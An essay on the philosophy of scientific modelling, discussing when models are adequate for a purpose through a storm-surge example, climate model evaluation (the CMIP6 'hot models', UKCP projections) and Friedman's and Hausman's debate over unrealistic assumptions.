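The index therefore depends partly on purposes, since Lindsay and Liu say that the test has to be sensitive to the failures that matter most, and somebody has to decide which those are. A test of the surge model that used only total surges in typical storms might never expose the errors, however many storms it covered. Lindsay and Liu also warn that the estimate is quite uncertain unless the full data set is more than about ten times as large as the index. Here it is only four times as large, so 315 is a better guide to these 1,239 women than to women in general. They meant the index for judging descriptions, not predictions. A close fit does not guarantee good decisions either, and there is a proof that choosing the model that fits the data best can mean missing one that would produce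 perfect plans.

### True in the respects that matter

Ronald Giere thought that philosophers had paid too much attention to how representations relate to the world and too little to the people who use them. In *How Models Are Used to Represent Reality* (2004), he proposed that scientists use models to represent aspects of the world for specific purposes. Like Mayo, he thought that only claims about a model, not the model itself, can be true. Such a claim says that the model is similar to a real system in certain respects and to a certain degree. A scientist has to specify which respects, because anything is similar to anything else in some way. For example, carbon dioxide at ordinary pressure is similar to an ideal gas in how its pressure, volume and temperature vary together, to within about half a per cent, but its molecules are not similar to an ideal gas's point particles.

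Paul Teller's *Twilight of the perfect model model* (2001) named the rival ideal of a perfect and complete copy. His later *Of course idealizations are incommensurable!* describes models as always limited in scope and never completely accurate, so which one is appropriate depends on people's interests. One of his examples is the speed of sound in air, which rises by about 0.6 metres per second for each degree of temperature. The air near the ceiling of a room is usually warmer than the air near the floor, so there is no single exact speed of sound in the room, and any single figure is already an idealization.

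Other philosophers keep truth as the goal but narrow it. Khalifa argues that science aims at true answers to relevant questions rather than truth as such. Michael Strevens holds that idealizations are harmless, and even informative, when they concern factors that make no difference to what a scientist wants to explain. All these views suggest that a model is adequate because some limited claim about how it matches the world is true.

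One such claim is that the surge model matches the sea in total surge, though not in the separate effects of wind and pressure, as long as the wind's effect is about two and a half times that of the pressure. Forecasters who had checked only the totals of past storms would leave out this condition, because they would find no sign of it in their records. Their claim would then turn out false in the next storm with very low pressure. They could find the fault by checking the figures for wind and pressure separately. Such a check may be impossible with a deep neural network, because its users generally have no good reason to think that its individual parts stand for individual aspects of the target, as Duede argues in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023).

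The example also shows how easily this view becomes empty. If a model gives the right answers, one can always say that it is similar to the world in giving those answers. That is true, but it doesn't explain the success. An explanation has to identify something else the model gets right, such as how wind pushes water towards a coast, and the surge model gets that wrong. It succeeds because wind and pressure usually contribute in a certain proportion in storms on this coast, a fact the model doesn't represent.

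Andersen's comparison in *Trueing* (2023) suits the case better. A mechanic trues a bicycle wheel by adjusting the tension in its spokes until the rim runs straight. Andersen thinks a model's idealizations, like spokes, are not false individually, and that what matters is how well people have trued the whole model to its target. The wind and pressure terms do balance each other in this way, but the comparison doesn't help the forecasters unless they know in which storms the terms will stop balancing.

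### Falsehoods that carry understanding

In *True Enough* (2017), Elgin argues that something can contribute to understanding without being true. She calls models and idealizations "felicitous falsehoods", and denies that they are mere aids to thinking that a finished science would discard. She compares a model to a paint sample card, which draws attention to its colour. A customer who knows how to use the card ignores its size and shape. Similarly, textbook drawings usually exaggerate the Earth's nearly circular orbit into a long oval. This lets students see that the orbit is an ellipse, but a student who takes the drawing literally may conclude that summer comes when the Earth is near the sun.

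Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism*, also holds that idealizations help because they are false. She argues against veritism, the view that an explanation has to be true or approximately true. Biologists explain why cooperation emerges with models that assume a trait spreads in proportion to its success and ignore how genes actually pass it on. Adding the real genetics would give a more accurate account of one species but obscure a pattern that covers both bacteria and governments. Potochnik points out that scientists keep using such simplified explanations when more accurate ones are available, and often have several explanations of the same thing, each suited to a different interest. If the only aim were to make explanations as true as possible, scientists ought to be replacing or merging them.

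One answer in defense of truth, from *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods*, is that Elgin's falsehoods have only instrumental value. They help people reach an understanding without being part of what is understood. Potochnik replies that an idealization also conveys something about its subject. Biologists who treat a species as though its traits spread in proportion to their success indicate that its real genetics will not stop it from fitting that pattern.

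The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. Potochnik accepts that explanations must be accurate in some way, and that an idealized model as a whole should be approximately true even if its assumptions are not. Elgin says that the regularities a good model reveals are real. Their opponents agree that idealizations are valuable. A scientist could probably build and use the same model in the same way whichever side she took. The dispute may matter more for scientific realism. Potochnik, in *Truth and Reality*, argues that one can be a realist without thinking that theories should be true, whereas Martín Villuendas (2025), in *Scientific understanding*, holds that if either realism or veritism fails, so does the other.

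Elgin and Potochnik also disagree about whether we need idealizations only because our minds are limited. They both discuss a model of a drop of water breaking away from a tap. Close to the breaking point, physicists can ignore gravity and treat the water as a thin vertical line, and the model then shows why drops of different liquids have the same shape as they break. Potochnik stresses that nobody could solve the full equations. Elgin replies that solving them would not be enough to show someone that gravity makes no difference. Elgin seems to be right. A being with unlimited powers of calculation could find this out by solving the equations again without gravity, but it would then be using a false model to do so.

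Elgin's account distinguishes the model of car buyers from the surge model. A felicitous falsehood has to give access to some feature of the target, and not by accident. Treating buyers as rational can do this because their mistakes are independent and so cancel out. An economist who knows this also knows when the assumption might fail, for example after everyone has seen a misleading advertisement. The surge model is adequate for forecasting typical storms, but its falsehoods are not felicitous. Its errors reveal nothing about the sea, and anyone who tried to learn from its wind figures would be misled.

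### Facts the job does not need

Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright go further and deny that empirical adequacy has any special place among the jobs of a theory. They define it more loosely than van Fraassen did, as getting most or the most central of a theory's empirical claims about right. They ask why someone who wants to cut bread should buy a Swiss Army knife, which costs more than a bread knife and cuts bread less well. Likewise, a theory that is right about many things may be a worse tool for one job. They consider two broad jobs, understanding the world and managing it.

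Ernest Rutherford's model of the atom, with electrons circling a nucleus, predicts badly because, under the physics of his day, the electrons would lose energy and spiral inwards, and all matter would collapse. Students still learn from it that the positive charge is concentrated in the middle, and they learn from its failure that an atom cannot be built this way. The economist Thomas Schelling moved coins around a checkerboard and found that they gathered into separate groups even when a coin moved only if at least two thirds of its neighbours were of the other kind. His model doesn't predict what will happen in any real city, but it shows that mild preferences could be enough to produce segregation. In economic forecasting, David Hendry recommends false models for areas where the real causes change often and unpredictably, because these models catch up quickly after a change. Milton Friedman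 similarly defended economic models that assume perfectly rational people, on the ground that the models predict well.

These examples are good evidence that a theory need not get most of its predictions right, but weaker evidence that it can succeed without truth. As Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright acknowledge, Schelling's result bears on cities only if people's preferences are something like the rule for moving the coins. They also say that a theory has to be right enough about the facts that matter for the job. They call this requirement trivial, but it is close to what Giere and Khalifa want. Unlike Giere and Khalifa, however, they do not think scientists ought to correct the remaining errors.

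On this view, nothing is wrong with the surge model in a typical storm, since the forecasters need only the total. The question is how they would know when to stop trusting it. Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright advise people to rely on a theory where they have long experience of it, build prototypes, leave a margin for error and check repeatedly. A margin of thirty centimetres would have saved the town in the storm with very low pressure. But the forecasters' experience was of typical storms, in which the model made no error, so their experience gave them no reason to choose that margin.

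Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright allow one reason to want a theory that is right about everything observable. Someone with such a theory could predict all kinds of things without ever considering which theory to use. They compare this person to a shopper who drives hundreds of miles to a store that sells everything, to avoid ever thinking about which shop is good for what. They regard this as extravagant, and it is for a scientist with a known task. It is less extravagant for someone who supplies a model to strangers and cannot choose the right one for each of them.

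### Can an idealization be false?

All these arguments assume that idealizations are false. Michael Kirchhoff denies this in *The Idealized Mind* (2025), a book about models of the mind and brain. He wants to defend scientific realism, and he worries that it is hard to reconcile with a science full of falsehoods. He therefore argues that the idealized parts of a model do not represent anything, and so are neither true nor false of the world.

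In *Challenging Kirchhoff on the Semantics of Models and Theories*, Drayson doubts that realism needs this defence. Realists believe that science gives us knowledge of the world, and idealizations seem to contribute to that knowledge. Drayson also thinks the defence creates a worse problem. On the usual account of meaning, to understand a statement is to know what would make it true. If talk of infinite populations had no truth conditions, it would be meaningless, and it is hard to see how anyone could reason with it. One has to understand what such talk would literally mean even to realize that a biologist does not mean it literally.

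In *Author's Reply to Zoe Drayson*, Kirchhoff answers that only the idealized parts of a model lack truth values, and that the other parts may well represent the target. In the Hardy–Weinberg model, he says, infinity is a mathematical tool that provides a baseline by removing the effects of chance. It does not misrepresent a population as infinite. Biologists can also use an idealization as the "if" part of a conditional and draw conclusions from it about things they can measure.

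The conditional is a sensible way to use the model, but it does not establish Kirchhoff's claim. Someone who says "if it rains, I'll stay at home" is not asserting that it will rain, and a biologist who reasons from an infinite population is not asserting that one exists. But "it will rain" is still true or false, and the speaker has to understand it. Kirchhoff could therefore say that biologists never assert their idealizations, which would explain why the falsehood does no harm, without denying that the idealizations are false.

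Drayson suggests another solution, drawing on work by Roman Frigg and James Nguyen. In *Mirrors Without Warnings*, they respond to Elgin by keeping truth as a requirement but dropping the assumption that models have to be read literally. The London Underground map spaces stations fairly evenly, which would be wrong in a scale drawing. But passengers know to read it for the order of the stops and the connections between lines, which it shows accurately.

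Under any of these proposals, a model's users still need a truth about how far to trust it. A biologist who applies the Hardy–Weinberg model to 50 animals should know that chance can easily move the shares by five percentage points, whether she calls the infinite population false, neither true nor false, or true if read properly. The surge model's overestimate of the wind is a mistake. Nobody chose it as a tool, and the forecasters have no convention for how to read it. If they described it as neither true nor false, they would be less likely to look for it.

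### Does adequacy for purpose hide the value of accuracy?

Parker considers the objection that her view makes accuracy seem no more important than speed or ease of use. The critic grants that practical limits matter today but expects them to fade as computers improve. Eventually, the critic argues, only the match between model and target will matter, and very accurate models will be best because they will be adequate for many different purposes.

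Parker agrees that accurate models are desirable for many purposes, now and in the future, but denies that they are always the best tool. Although faster computers will relax some limits, people will still struggle to follow models that are too complicated, so there may always be reasons to prefer simpler ones. She also says that the adequacy-for-purpose view is meant for today's science. Scientists who cannot run a model in time, or cannot understand it, fail to reach their goal just as surely as if the model were wrong about its target. In that limited sense, she thinks practical features are as important as accuracy.

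This is a good answer to anyone who thinks accuracy alone makes a model adequate, but a weaker one to the critic's point about a broad range of purposes. A forecaster who wants only the total surge in a typical storm loses nothing by using the model whose errors cancel. But an engineer who used it to find out how much of the surge comes from the wind would get a figure a fifth too high, and the forecaster's record of correct totals would give her no reason to doubt it.

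## How can a model be shown adequate before it is relied on?

The engineer who borrows the surge model to measure the effect of the wind may discover her mistake only after the sea wall is built. Before people rely on a model, they need evidence that it is adequate for the use they have in mind. Parker describes four sources of such evidence: how the model is built, how its parts perform, how well it does in a sample of the intended uses (a direct test), and how well it does in other uses, from which one must then argue to the intended use (an indirect test).

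### Four kinds of evidence

Sometimes a model's design is enough to show that it is inadequate for a purpose. Some climate models have a "slab" ocean, a layer of water that stores heat but has no currents. Such a model can't show how currents will change as greenhouse gases build up, and we can know this without running it. A promising design is less conclusive. If a strain of mice shares the relevant biochemical pathways with humans and is easy to keep in the laboratory, a researcher has some reason to think it will reveal whether a drug works in patients, but she still has to find out whether it does.

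Engineers often test the parts of a simulation separately, against limits they set in advance. For example, they might require one component's figures to stay within 5 per cent of the measured values. But parts that fail such a test can still add up to the right total, as in the surge model.

Direct tests are the most convincing where they are possible. A wind farm operator who wants to predict output to within a certain margin can compare forecasts with actual output on a large enough sample of typical days. Suppose she wants the forecast to fall within the margin at least 95 per cent of the time. If the true rate is just below that and the days are independent, she needs 59 successes in a row, or about two months of daily forecasts, before the chance of such a lucky run drops below 5 per cent.

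Climate scientists usually average over thirty years to separate climate from weather, so 59 separate periods would span 1,770 years. A worse problem is that each climate projection assumes a certain path of emissions, called a scenario. A government wants to compare a future with high emissions to one with low emissions, but at most one of these will happen. The group that writes the scenarios for the main international modelling project now considers emissions as high as those in its old top scenario implausible, according to Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues' *Guest post* (2026) on the climate website Carbon Brief. Scientists will therefore probably never be able to check the many projections made under that scenario against the climate they describe. They could wait until 2060, run today's models with the emissions that actually occurred, and compare the results with the record, but by then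 the people who needed the projections would have made their decisions.

In other cases a direct test is possible but undesirable. Testing a model of how radioactive material would spread from a local nuclear reactor would require a breach. Engineers can instead check how well the model predicts the spread of other substances released elsewhere. Success in flat places is only weak evidence if the reactor stands among hills, because hills change how the air moves. The Dutch team that modelled the Rhine delta also used indirect tests. For example, they changed the dikes in the model and considered whether experts and stakeholders would find the resulting fall in flood damage plausible. This can catch a gross mistake, but not one that the experts share.

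Parker offers no formula for combining such evidence into an overall judgment. Every indirect test needs an argument that success in one use makes success in another likely, and she thinks the strength of that argument is sometimes very hard to judge.

### What does a match with the past confirm?

Climate scientists test their models mainly against the past, so it matters what a match with past climate is evidence for. In her paper for *Confirmation and Climate Models* (2009), a symposium with Parker, the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd held that each model is a hypothesis about how the climate works, and that a good match with observations confirms it.

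She thought climate models had more support than people realized, because scientists listed the models' successes without considering them together. A model that gets global temperature right may well get rainfall wrong. If it gets both right, and scientists check them against separate data, the two successes count for more than either would alone. Models had also reproduced the main features of the ice-age climate of 21,000 years ago, and recent changes in the height of the tropopause, the boundary between the lower and upper atmosphere. Modellers don't use tropopause data to build their models, so they can't have adjusted the models to match it.

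Lloyd also counted evidence for a model's components as evidence for the model. The models she discussed divide the atmosphere into boxes 100 to 300 kilometres wide. Clouds are much smaller, so modellers represent their overall effect with formulas. If field measurements and laboratory experiments support such a formula, she argued, they also support the model that contains it.

Parker (2009), in *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling*, replied that a good match might confirm a hypothesis about the model's adequacy for a particular purpose, but not the model itself. Lloyd also said that people should judge models relative to their purposes, so the two views are closer than they sound, but Parker's change makes evaluation considerably harder. An accurate copy of the climate ought to match every accurate measurement. Much less follows from the hypothesis that a model is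 adequate for predicting the change in global temperature over the next fifty years to within half a degree, an example Steele and Werndl (2013) use to explain Parker's point in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*. Past temperatures seem relevant to that hypothesis, but past rainfall is relevant only if scientists understand how changes in rainfall and temperature are connected.

One of Lloyd's own examples shows the difference. In 2007 the climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl compared 11 models that all simulated the warming of the twentieth century well. They differed by a factor of two in how strongly they responded to a change in the atmosphere, and by up to a factor of three in the effect of aerosols, tiny airborne particles that on balance cool the planet. Some invented numbers show how such different models can produce the same past warming. Suppose that greenhouse gases have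 added 2.5 watts of heating to each square metre of the Earth. In model A, aerosols offset 0.5 watts and each remaining watt warms the planet by 0.4 °C. In model B, aerosols offset 1.5 watts and each remaining watt warms the planet by 0.8 °C. Both models give 0.8 °C of warming. If the heating from greenhouse gases then doubles to 5 watts and people clean up the air until the aerosols are gone, model A gives 2 °C of warming and model B gives 4 °C.

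The disagreement hardly matters for Lloyd's main conclusion that greenhouse gases caused the warming. In both models the planet would have cooled without them, and it is reassuring that such different models agree. But the models' match with the past is much less useful to someone deciding how high to build a sea wall. Kiehl expected the differences between models to matter less in future, as greenhouse gases outgrow everything else. That is true of the differences in aerosols, but a twofold difference in the response to greenhouse gases matters more as the gases build up.

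Lloyd could answer that more varied evidence would distinguish A from B, and she would probably be right. Better aerosol measurements might show that one of the models is wrong about aerosols. But scientists would choose those measurements because they had asked which errors could spoil the prediction, and Parker wants evaluators to start with that question.

### Tuning a model and testing it on the same data

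Models A and B might both give the right amount of warming because their makers tuned them to. Many climate scientists hold that data used to tune a model cannot also count as evidence for it. Steele and Werndl think this rule is wrong as it stands, because tuning is already a kind of test. A modeller who picks the setting that fits best has found evidence for that setting over the others.

They also defend a bolder claim, that the same data can support one type of model over another. They use the Bayesian account of evidence, in which data support whichever type of model makes them more probable on average across its settings. The average weights each setting by how plausible it was before the data were considered. Suppose two types of model each have four equally plausible settings. Under the first type, the observed data have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, an average of 0.2. Under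 the second, the probabilities are 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, an average of 0.025. A modeller can use the data to choose the best setting for each type, and the same data support the first type over the second by eight to one.

People rightly worry that a model can be tuned to fit almost any data, and the average also accounts for this by giving such a model little credit for fitting. Suppose a third type has 100 equally plausible settings, one of which gives the data a probability of 0.8 while the rest give practically zero. Tuned to that one setting, it fits better than the other two types. But its average is only 0.008, so the data support the first type over it by 25 to one.

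Climate scientists can rarely do this calculation, because they would have to say how plausible each setting was before they looked at the data. To show that a model is good, not just better than a particular rival, they would also have to allow for all the models nobody has thought of. Steele and Werndl accept that strong claims of confirmation may often fail for reasons like these, or because the future will differ from the past. They deny only that the claims fail because the same data were used for tuning and testing. If rainfall records have no bearing on whether a model can predict temperature, testing the model against them won't show that it can, even if nobody has used them for tuning.

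### Settling for possibilities

In 2014 Joel Katzav went further, proposing that scientists stop asking whether a climate model is adequate for predicting the distant future to within a stated margin, because they usually cannot tell. Instead, they should ask whether the model's results are real possibilities, meaning roughly that nobody has good reason to think things could not turn out that way. A water company could then prepare for a drought that appeared in a simulation without anyone having to claim that it was likely.

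Parker replied that Katzav had only changed the purpose. Under his proposal, scientists would still assess whether a model is adequate for revealing what might happen. She thinks evaluators can often do the same in other cases, looking for an easier purpose that is still worth achieving when nobody can show that a model is adequate for an ambitious one.

This saves her view from the objection but does not resolve Katzav's doubts about prediction. Whether possibilities are enough depends on what the water company has to decide. A list of possible droughts is useful if the company only wants to know what its reservoir might have to withstand. To decide whether a second reservoir is worth the money, it also needs some idea of how likely those droughts are. Possibility is also an easy standard to meet, since without further evidence both model A's 2 °C and model B's 4 °C would meet it.

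### The models that ran hot

Climate scientists met a problem of this kind in the sixth round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP6), in which modelling centres around the world ran the same experiments to compare their models. One thing they compared was equilibrium climate sensitivity, which is how much the Earth's average surface temperature would eventually rise if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed at that level. It was above 5 °C in 10 of 55 models. About a quarter of the models were more sensitive than any in the previous round, according to Carbon Brief's *Guest post* (2022). The UK's two new models were among the most sensitive, at about 5.4 and 5.5 °C, as the Met Office's *New flagship climate models* reported.

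Other evidence pointed to a lower figure. In 2020 Steven Sherwood and colleagues combined temperature records, traces of ancient climates and knowledge of the physical processes, and concluded that climate sensitivity was probably between 2.6 and 4.1 °C. The hottest models also tended to reproduce past temperatures poorly, and those that scientists tested on the last ice age did not simulate its climate well. These were indirect tests of the sort Lloyd recommended.

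The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had mostly averaged the projections of different climate models, giving each model equal weight. For its 2021 report, it instead projected the pace of warming by combining results from three studies, which weighted models by how well they matched past temperatures, with those from a much simpler climate model tuned to the best estimate of climate sensitivity. This gave 0.2 to 0.7 °C less warming by 2100 than the plain average, depending on the scenario.

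Hausfather and colleagues (2022), in *Climate simulations*, urged other scientists to stop using the plain average too. Climate Foresight's *The "hot model" problem* gives an example of what can go wrong. Under a high-emissions scenario, one team projected warming of about 5 °C by the end of the century and 18 °C by 2300, which would cause a mass extinction in the oceans.

The IPCC still kept the hot models. It also described the climate at given amounts of warming, whenever they occur, and scientists can use every model for this. Suppose the world has warmed by 1.4 °C so far. A hot model adds 0.4 °C per decade and a cooler one adds 0.25 °C, so they reach 2 °C after 15 and 24 years. In both, the heaviest storms bring 7 per cent more rain for each degree of warming. If an engineer asks about storms 24 years from now, the hot model has warmed by another 0.96 °C and gives 6.7 per cent more rain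 than today, while the cooler one has warmed by 0.6 °C and gives 4.2 per cent. If she asks instead about storms when warming reaches 2 °C, both models give 4.2 per cent, because the hot model's error about the date doesn't affect the answer.

That doesn't show that hot models are adequate for describing a warmer world, since a model that fails at one task may fail at others too. The argument for using them rests on the claim that most features of the climate depend mainly on how warm the world is. Carbon Brief notes some exceptions, in which the speed of the warming or the location of aerosols also matters. A model that is too hot because it misrepresents clouds might also put the warming in the wrong places. But some important questions have little to do with sensitivity. Projections of drought in the south-west of North America vary widely, but the variation is largely unrelated to how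 hot the models run, so dropping the hot ones would lose information for no good reason.

Hausfather and colleagues wrote that the world looks largely the same at 2 °C however it gets there. Hulme, in *Climate alone won't define future worlds*, objected that economics, technology and politics could produce radically different worlds at the same temperature. He is right, and predicting how people will fare at 2 °C takes more than a climate model. But his objection applies equally to hot and cool models.

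The hot models are also useful for studying unlikely disasters. The IPCC's figures still implied about a one in twenty chance that the true sensitivity was above 5 °C, and a government may want to know what that would be like. Katzav's standard suits this purpose well.

For work in which dates do matter, Hausfather and colleagues suggested a simple screen based on the transient climate response, which is how much a model has warmed when carbon dioxide doubles after rising by 1 per cent a year. Doubling takes about 70 years at that rate, too short for the deep ocean to finish warming, so the transient response is smaller than the equilibrium sensitivity. Keeping only models with a transient response between 1.4 and 2.2 °C removes about 40 per cent of them, and the average of the rest is close to the IPCC's projections.

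### Were they too hot after all?

The case for that screen rests largely on past temperatures, and in 2026 two teams drew different conclusions from them. Both used an emergent constraint. In this method, scientists plot each model's past warming against its transient response and fit a line through the points. They then use the line to find the response that corresponds to the observed warming.

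Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years*, did this with 31 models. They measured the warming between the periods around 1980 and around 2019, including the record years 2023 and 2024. They estimated the transient response at 1.81 °C, with a 90 per cent range from 1.28 to 2.33 °C. This estimate is only slightly higher than earlier ones, and it excludes the hottest models.

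In *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026) argue that the earlier screening was biased against the hot models. One influential study had used temperatures from 1981 to 2014, when natural variations slowed warming. A model with the right response to carbon dioxide could therefore have looked too hot. Gyuleva and colleagues estimate that studies using data up to 2014 underestimated the transient response by about 0.3 °C, partly for this reason and partly because they missed the warming that followed.

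Gyuleva and colleagues also used satellite measurements, available since 2001, of the sunlight the Earth absorbs and the heat it gives off. Models with a strong transient response warm quickly, so they radiate more heat to space, but they also absorb more sunlight as clouds change and ice melts. The measured trends look more like those in the hotter models. Using temperatures and radiation together, the team gets a range of 1.9 to 2.6 °C.

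Gyuleva and colleagues found that no model matched both the temperature trend since 1981 and the radiation trend since 2001. When they corrected for natural variations and started both trends in 2001, one family of models matched both. A scientist who keeps the models that fit the record will therefore keep different models depending on which record she uses, so she has to decide which record matters for her purpose. Gyuleva and colleagues suspect that models link temperature and radiation wrongly, that the climate has behaved differently in recent decades, or both. An error in the models would be a problem for both teams, because an emergent constraint can mislead if all the models share an error in the quantity it relies on.

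The study has since appeared in the journal *Earth's Future*. In *The world is on track to warm 25% more*, Aris (2026) quotes Gyuleva as saying that the results still need support from other sources. Aris also reports that Drew Shindell of Duke University welcomed the correction for natural variations but was not yet convinced that radiation trends are a good way to judge models.

The two teams' ranges overlap between 1.9 and 2.33 °C, so both could be right. But the case against the moderately hot models is weaker than it was in 2022. The screen that Hausfather and colleagues proposed would exclude more than half of Gyuleva and colleagues' range. The UK's two models, with a transient response of about 2.7 °C, are still outside both ranges.

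CMIP7, the next round, ran its first simulations of the new scenarios in spring 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026). By mid-November, scientists were discussing early results at an online seminar, described in *All things CMIP7* (2026) by EERIE, a European project on ocean eddies. It is too early to say how many of the new models project too much warming. Scientists can test them on some of the years that the earlier screening missed, because their simulations of the past go up to 2021, while those of CMIP6 stopped in 2014.

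GC5, a recent version of the Met Office's main model, produces better weather forecasts and more realistic monsoons than its predecessors. At low resolution, however, it has a climate sensitivity of 6.7 °C and overstates the warming of recent decades. Its success at forecasting weather did not indicate whether it could project a century of warming. UKESM's *Using Model Outputs* explains that British modellers tuned a new version for CMIP7 to keep its sensitivity below 4 °C.

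The tuning may well make the model more useful for projecting the pace of warming, but nobody can then cite its sensitivity as new support for the IPCC's range. The worry about counting evidence twice is justified here. Steele and Werndl would agree, since they accept that evidence already built into someone's starting assumptions cannot count again. If many centres tuned their models this way, the results would agree more closely without anyone having learned more about the climate. If the IPCC's range proved too low, all the models would share that error.

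### Local projections for Britain

Councils and water companies need more local detail than a global average gives them. In 2009 the UK government released the UKCP09 projections, which gave probabilities for changes in climate up to the end of the century in squares 25 kilometres wide. With medium emissions, for example, the central estimate of summer warming in parts of southern England by the 2080s was 4.2 °C, with a 10 per cent chance of less than 2.2 °C and a 10 per cent chance of more than 6.8 °C.

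The UKCP09 team started from HadCM3, a Met Office global model with grid boxes roughly 300 kilometres wide. They ran many versions of it with different settings for uncertain processes, gave more weight to the versions that matched observations, and used a finer regional model to add local detail. They also compared HadCM3 with models from other centres to estimate the size of the errors that would remain whatever the settings.

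Frigg, Smith and Stainforth (2015) doubted that anyone could make trustworthy projections of this kind with today's models. They did not dispute the evidence that people are warming the planet, or that global models have some skill for whole continents. Their earlier paper, *The Myopia of Imperfect Climate Models*, says that even a rough idea of what is likely to happen may be reason enough to cut emissions. A council choosing the size of a storm drain needs more precise projections.

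Their objection to comparing a model with other models is especially strong. The comparison measures how far models are from each other, which may be very different from how far they are from the truth. If several models differ from each other by half a degree but are all two degrees too warm, the comparison will reveal only the half degree. This is a real danger because modelling centres use much of the same physics and share many gaps in their knowledge.

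Smith (2009), in *When Might a Climate Model Prove Fit-for-Purpose?*, says it is hard to justify the claim that figures from the best available model are always of value. This is a reason to reject the defence of UKCP09 that planners have to use something and its figures were the best available. Such figures can even do harm, because a council that believes a precise probability may leave a smaller margin for error than one that knows it is guessing.

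Frigg and Smith, with other co-authors, also argued from a much simpler model, of the fish in a pond. Suppose the population is a share x of the most the pond can hold, and a year later that share is 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3, the formula gives 0.84, 0.54, 0.99, 0.02, 0.09 and 0.32. If the 4 is really 3.98, the sixth figure is 0.64, twice as large. A very slight error in the equation can therefore make a forecast badly wrong within a few years. Frigg, Smith and their co-authors showed that giving probabilities instead of single figures does not always help, because the probabilities can be badly wrong too. Climate models also contain equations in which small differences can grow, and modellers know that their equations are not exactly right.

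Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied in 2016 that the intended scope of this argument was unclear. If it applied to every model with such equations, it would discredit a great deal of climate science, but it might be aimed only at ambitious projects like UKCP09. They also pointed out that it is an argument by analogy, so it is weaker where the climate modeller's task differs from the pond forecaster's. The pond forecaster follows a population step by step, whereas much of climate science studies how long-term averages respond to a lasting change, such as extra carbon dioxide. Nobody can forecast London's weather for a particular day in 2050, but it is safe to say that July will be warmer than January.

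This is a good defence of global warming projections but a weaker one of UKCP09. The objection that models share errors does not depend on the pond example. Local averages are also harder to get right than global ones, because rainfall in one small part of Britain depends on the usual paths of storms, and a model can misplace these while getting the global temperature right.

The next set of national projections, UKCP18, first appeared in 2018. Its makers kept and updated the probabilities for 25-kilometre squares. They also added sets of individual simulations, with a grid of 60 kilometres for the globe, 12 for Europe and, from 2019, 2.2 for the UK, which is fine enough to represent large thunderstorms. They attached no probabilities to these simulations and offered them as examples of how the climate might develop, much as Katzav had recommended. A drainage engineer can use the finest ones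 to see how violent a summer downpour could become, but not to work out how likely it is.

She also has to be careful about dates, because the worst downpours probably come too early in the 2.2-kilometre simulations. These assume very high emissions, and the Met Office model behind them warms quickly. She can avoid this problem by using the storms that occur at 2 °C of global warming, whatever the year, as the IPCC did with the hot models. That works only if the storms depend on how warm the world is and not on how fast it got there, which she would need to check separately.

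## What happens when a model is put to a use its makers did not plan?

The drainage engineer who uses storms from a climate model has to find out what those storms depend on before she can trust them for another date. Economists have long argued about whether anyone needs to examine a model's workings in this way. The argument goes back to Milton Friedman (1953), who defended economics in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* against the charge that its assumptions are unrealistic.

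Economists often assume that a firm knows its costs and the demand for its product exactly, and chooses its output to maximize profit. When researchers asked businessmen how they set prices, few described doing this. Friedman thought such surveys were largely irrelevant. He argued that an important theory explains a lot with a little, so its assumptions have to be false as descriptions. They need only be "sufficiently good approximations for the purpose in hand", and in his view the only way to find out whether they are is to see whether the theory's predictions are accurate enough.

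His simplest example is the formula for a falling body, s = ½gt², which gives the distance s fallen in a time t under gravity g. It is exactly right only in a vacuum. A ball dropped from a roof follows it closely, but a feather does not. A ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet doesn't follow it either, even though the air there is thinner and the assumption of a vacuum is nearer the truth. According to the formula, the ball should be falling at about 545 miles an hour after the first 10,000 feet, but a real baseball stops speeding up at less than a third of that. Air pressure alone therefore doesn't show when the formula will work.

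Friedman also described a model that works for one purpose and fails for another. He expected that economists could predict the effect of a higher cigarette tax on prices fairly well by treating the manufacturers as perfect competitors, firms that sell identical products and cannot influence the price. The same assumption would have been a poor guide to how they would respond to price controls in the Second World War. Their costs rose, and perfect competitors unable to raise their prices would have cut production. The manufacturers instead increased production substantially, presumably to protect their brands and market shares. Friedman therefore accepted that a model's success for one purpose does not guarantee success for another, though he thought it should make us somewhat more confident, depending on how closely the two purposes are related.

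### The used car

The philosopher Daniel Hausman (1992), in *Why Look Under the Hood?*, set out an argument that he thought many economists had taken from Friedman's essay, whether or not it was all that Friedman meant:

1. A good hypothesis correctly predicts the phenomena it is meant to explain.
2. Therefore, the only test of a hypothesis is whether it correctly predicts those phenomena.
3. Therefore, nothing else about a hypothesis, including whether its assumptions are realistic, is relevant to judging it.

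Hausman accepted the starting point for the sake of argument but denied that the rest follows. He gave the example of a used car, which is good if it drives safely, economically and comfortably. Hardly any buyer would judge the car by a road test alone and ignore what a mechanic found under the hood, though the same reasoning implies that she should. A road test is only a small sample of the driving she will do. If she could easily test the car on every journey it would ever make, she would have no reason to open the hood. Since she can't, the mechanic's opinion is useful, especially when the car has broken down or she wants to use it in new conditions.

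Friedman's conclusion therefore follows only if past tests settle how the model will perform in every use that matters. Sometimes they nearly do. Hausman granted that if a friend's old Mustang has run without trouble for seven years, there is less reason to inspect the engine. His own argument holds only if some use remains untested and an inspection would reveal something about that use. The falling ball shows that an inspection may not, since someone who knew only that the air is thinner at 30,000 feet would wrongly expect the formula to work better there. The mechanic has to know which faults matter for which journeys, as Hausman showed when he pointed out that a broken air conditioner makes no difference in Alaska.

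Another of Friedman's examples supports Hausman. Friedman proposed that the leaves on a tree are arranged as if each one sought the most sunlight and could move at once to any free position. He said that the leaves' inability to move is irrelevant to where the hypothesis works. Suppose a gardener wants to know how the tree will respond if she builds a wall that shades one side of it in July. According to the hypothesis, the leaves will rearrange themselves immediately. In reality they will stay where they are, and the tree will adjust only as new leaves grow. Anyone who knows that leaves cannot move could foresee this error before the wall is built.

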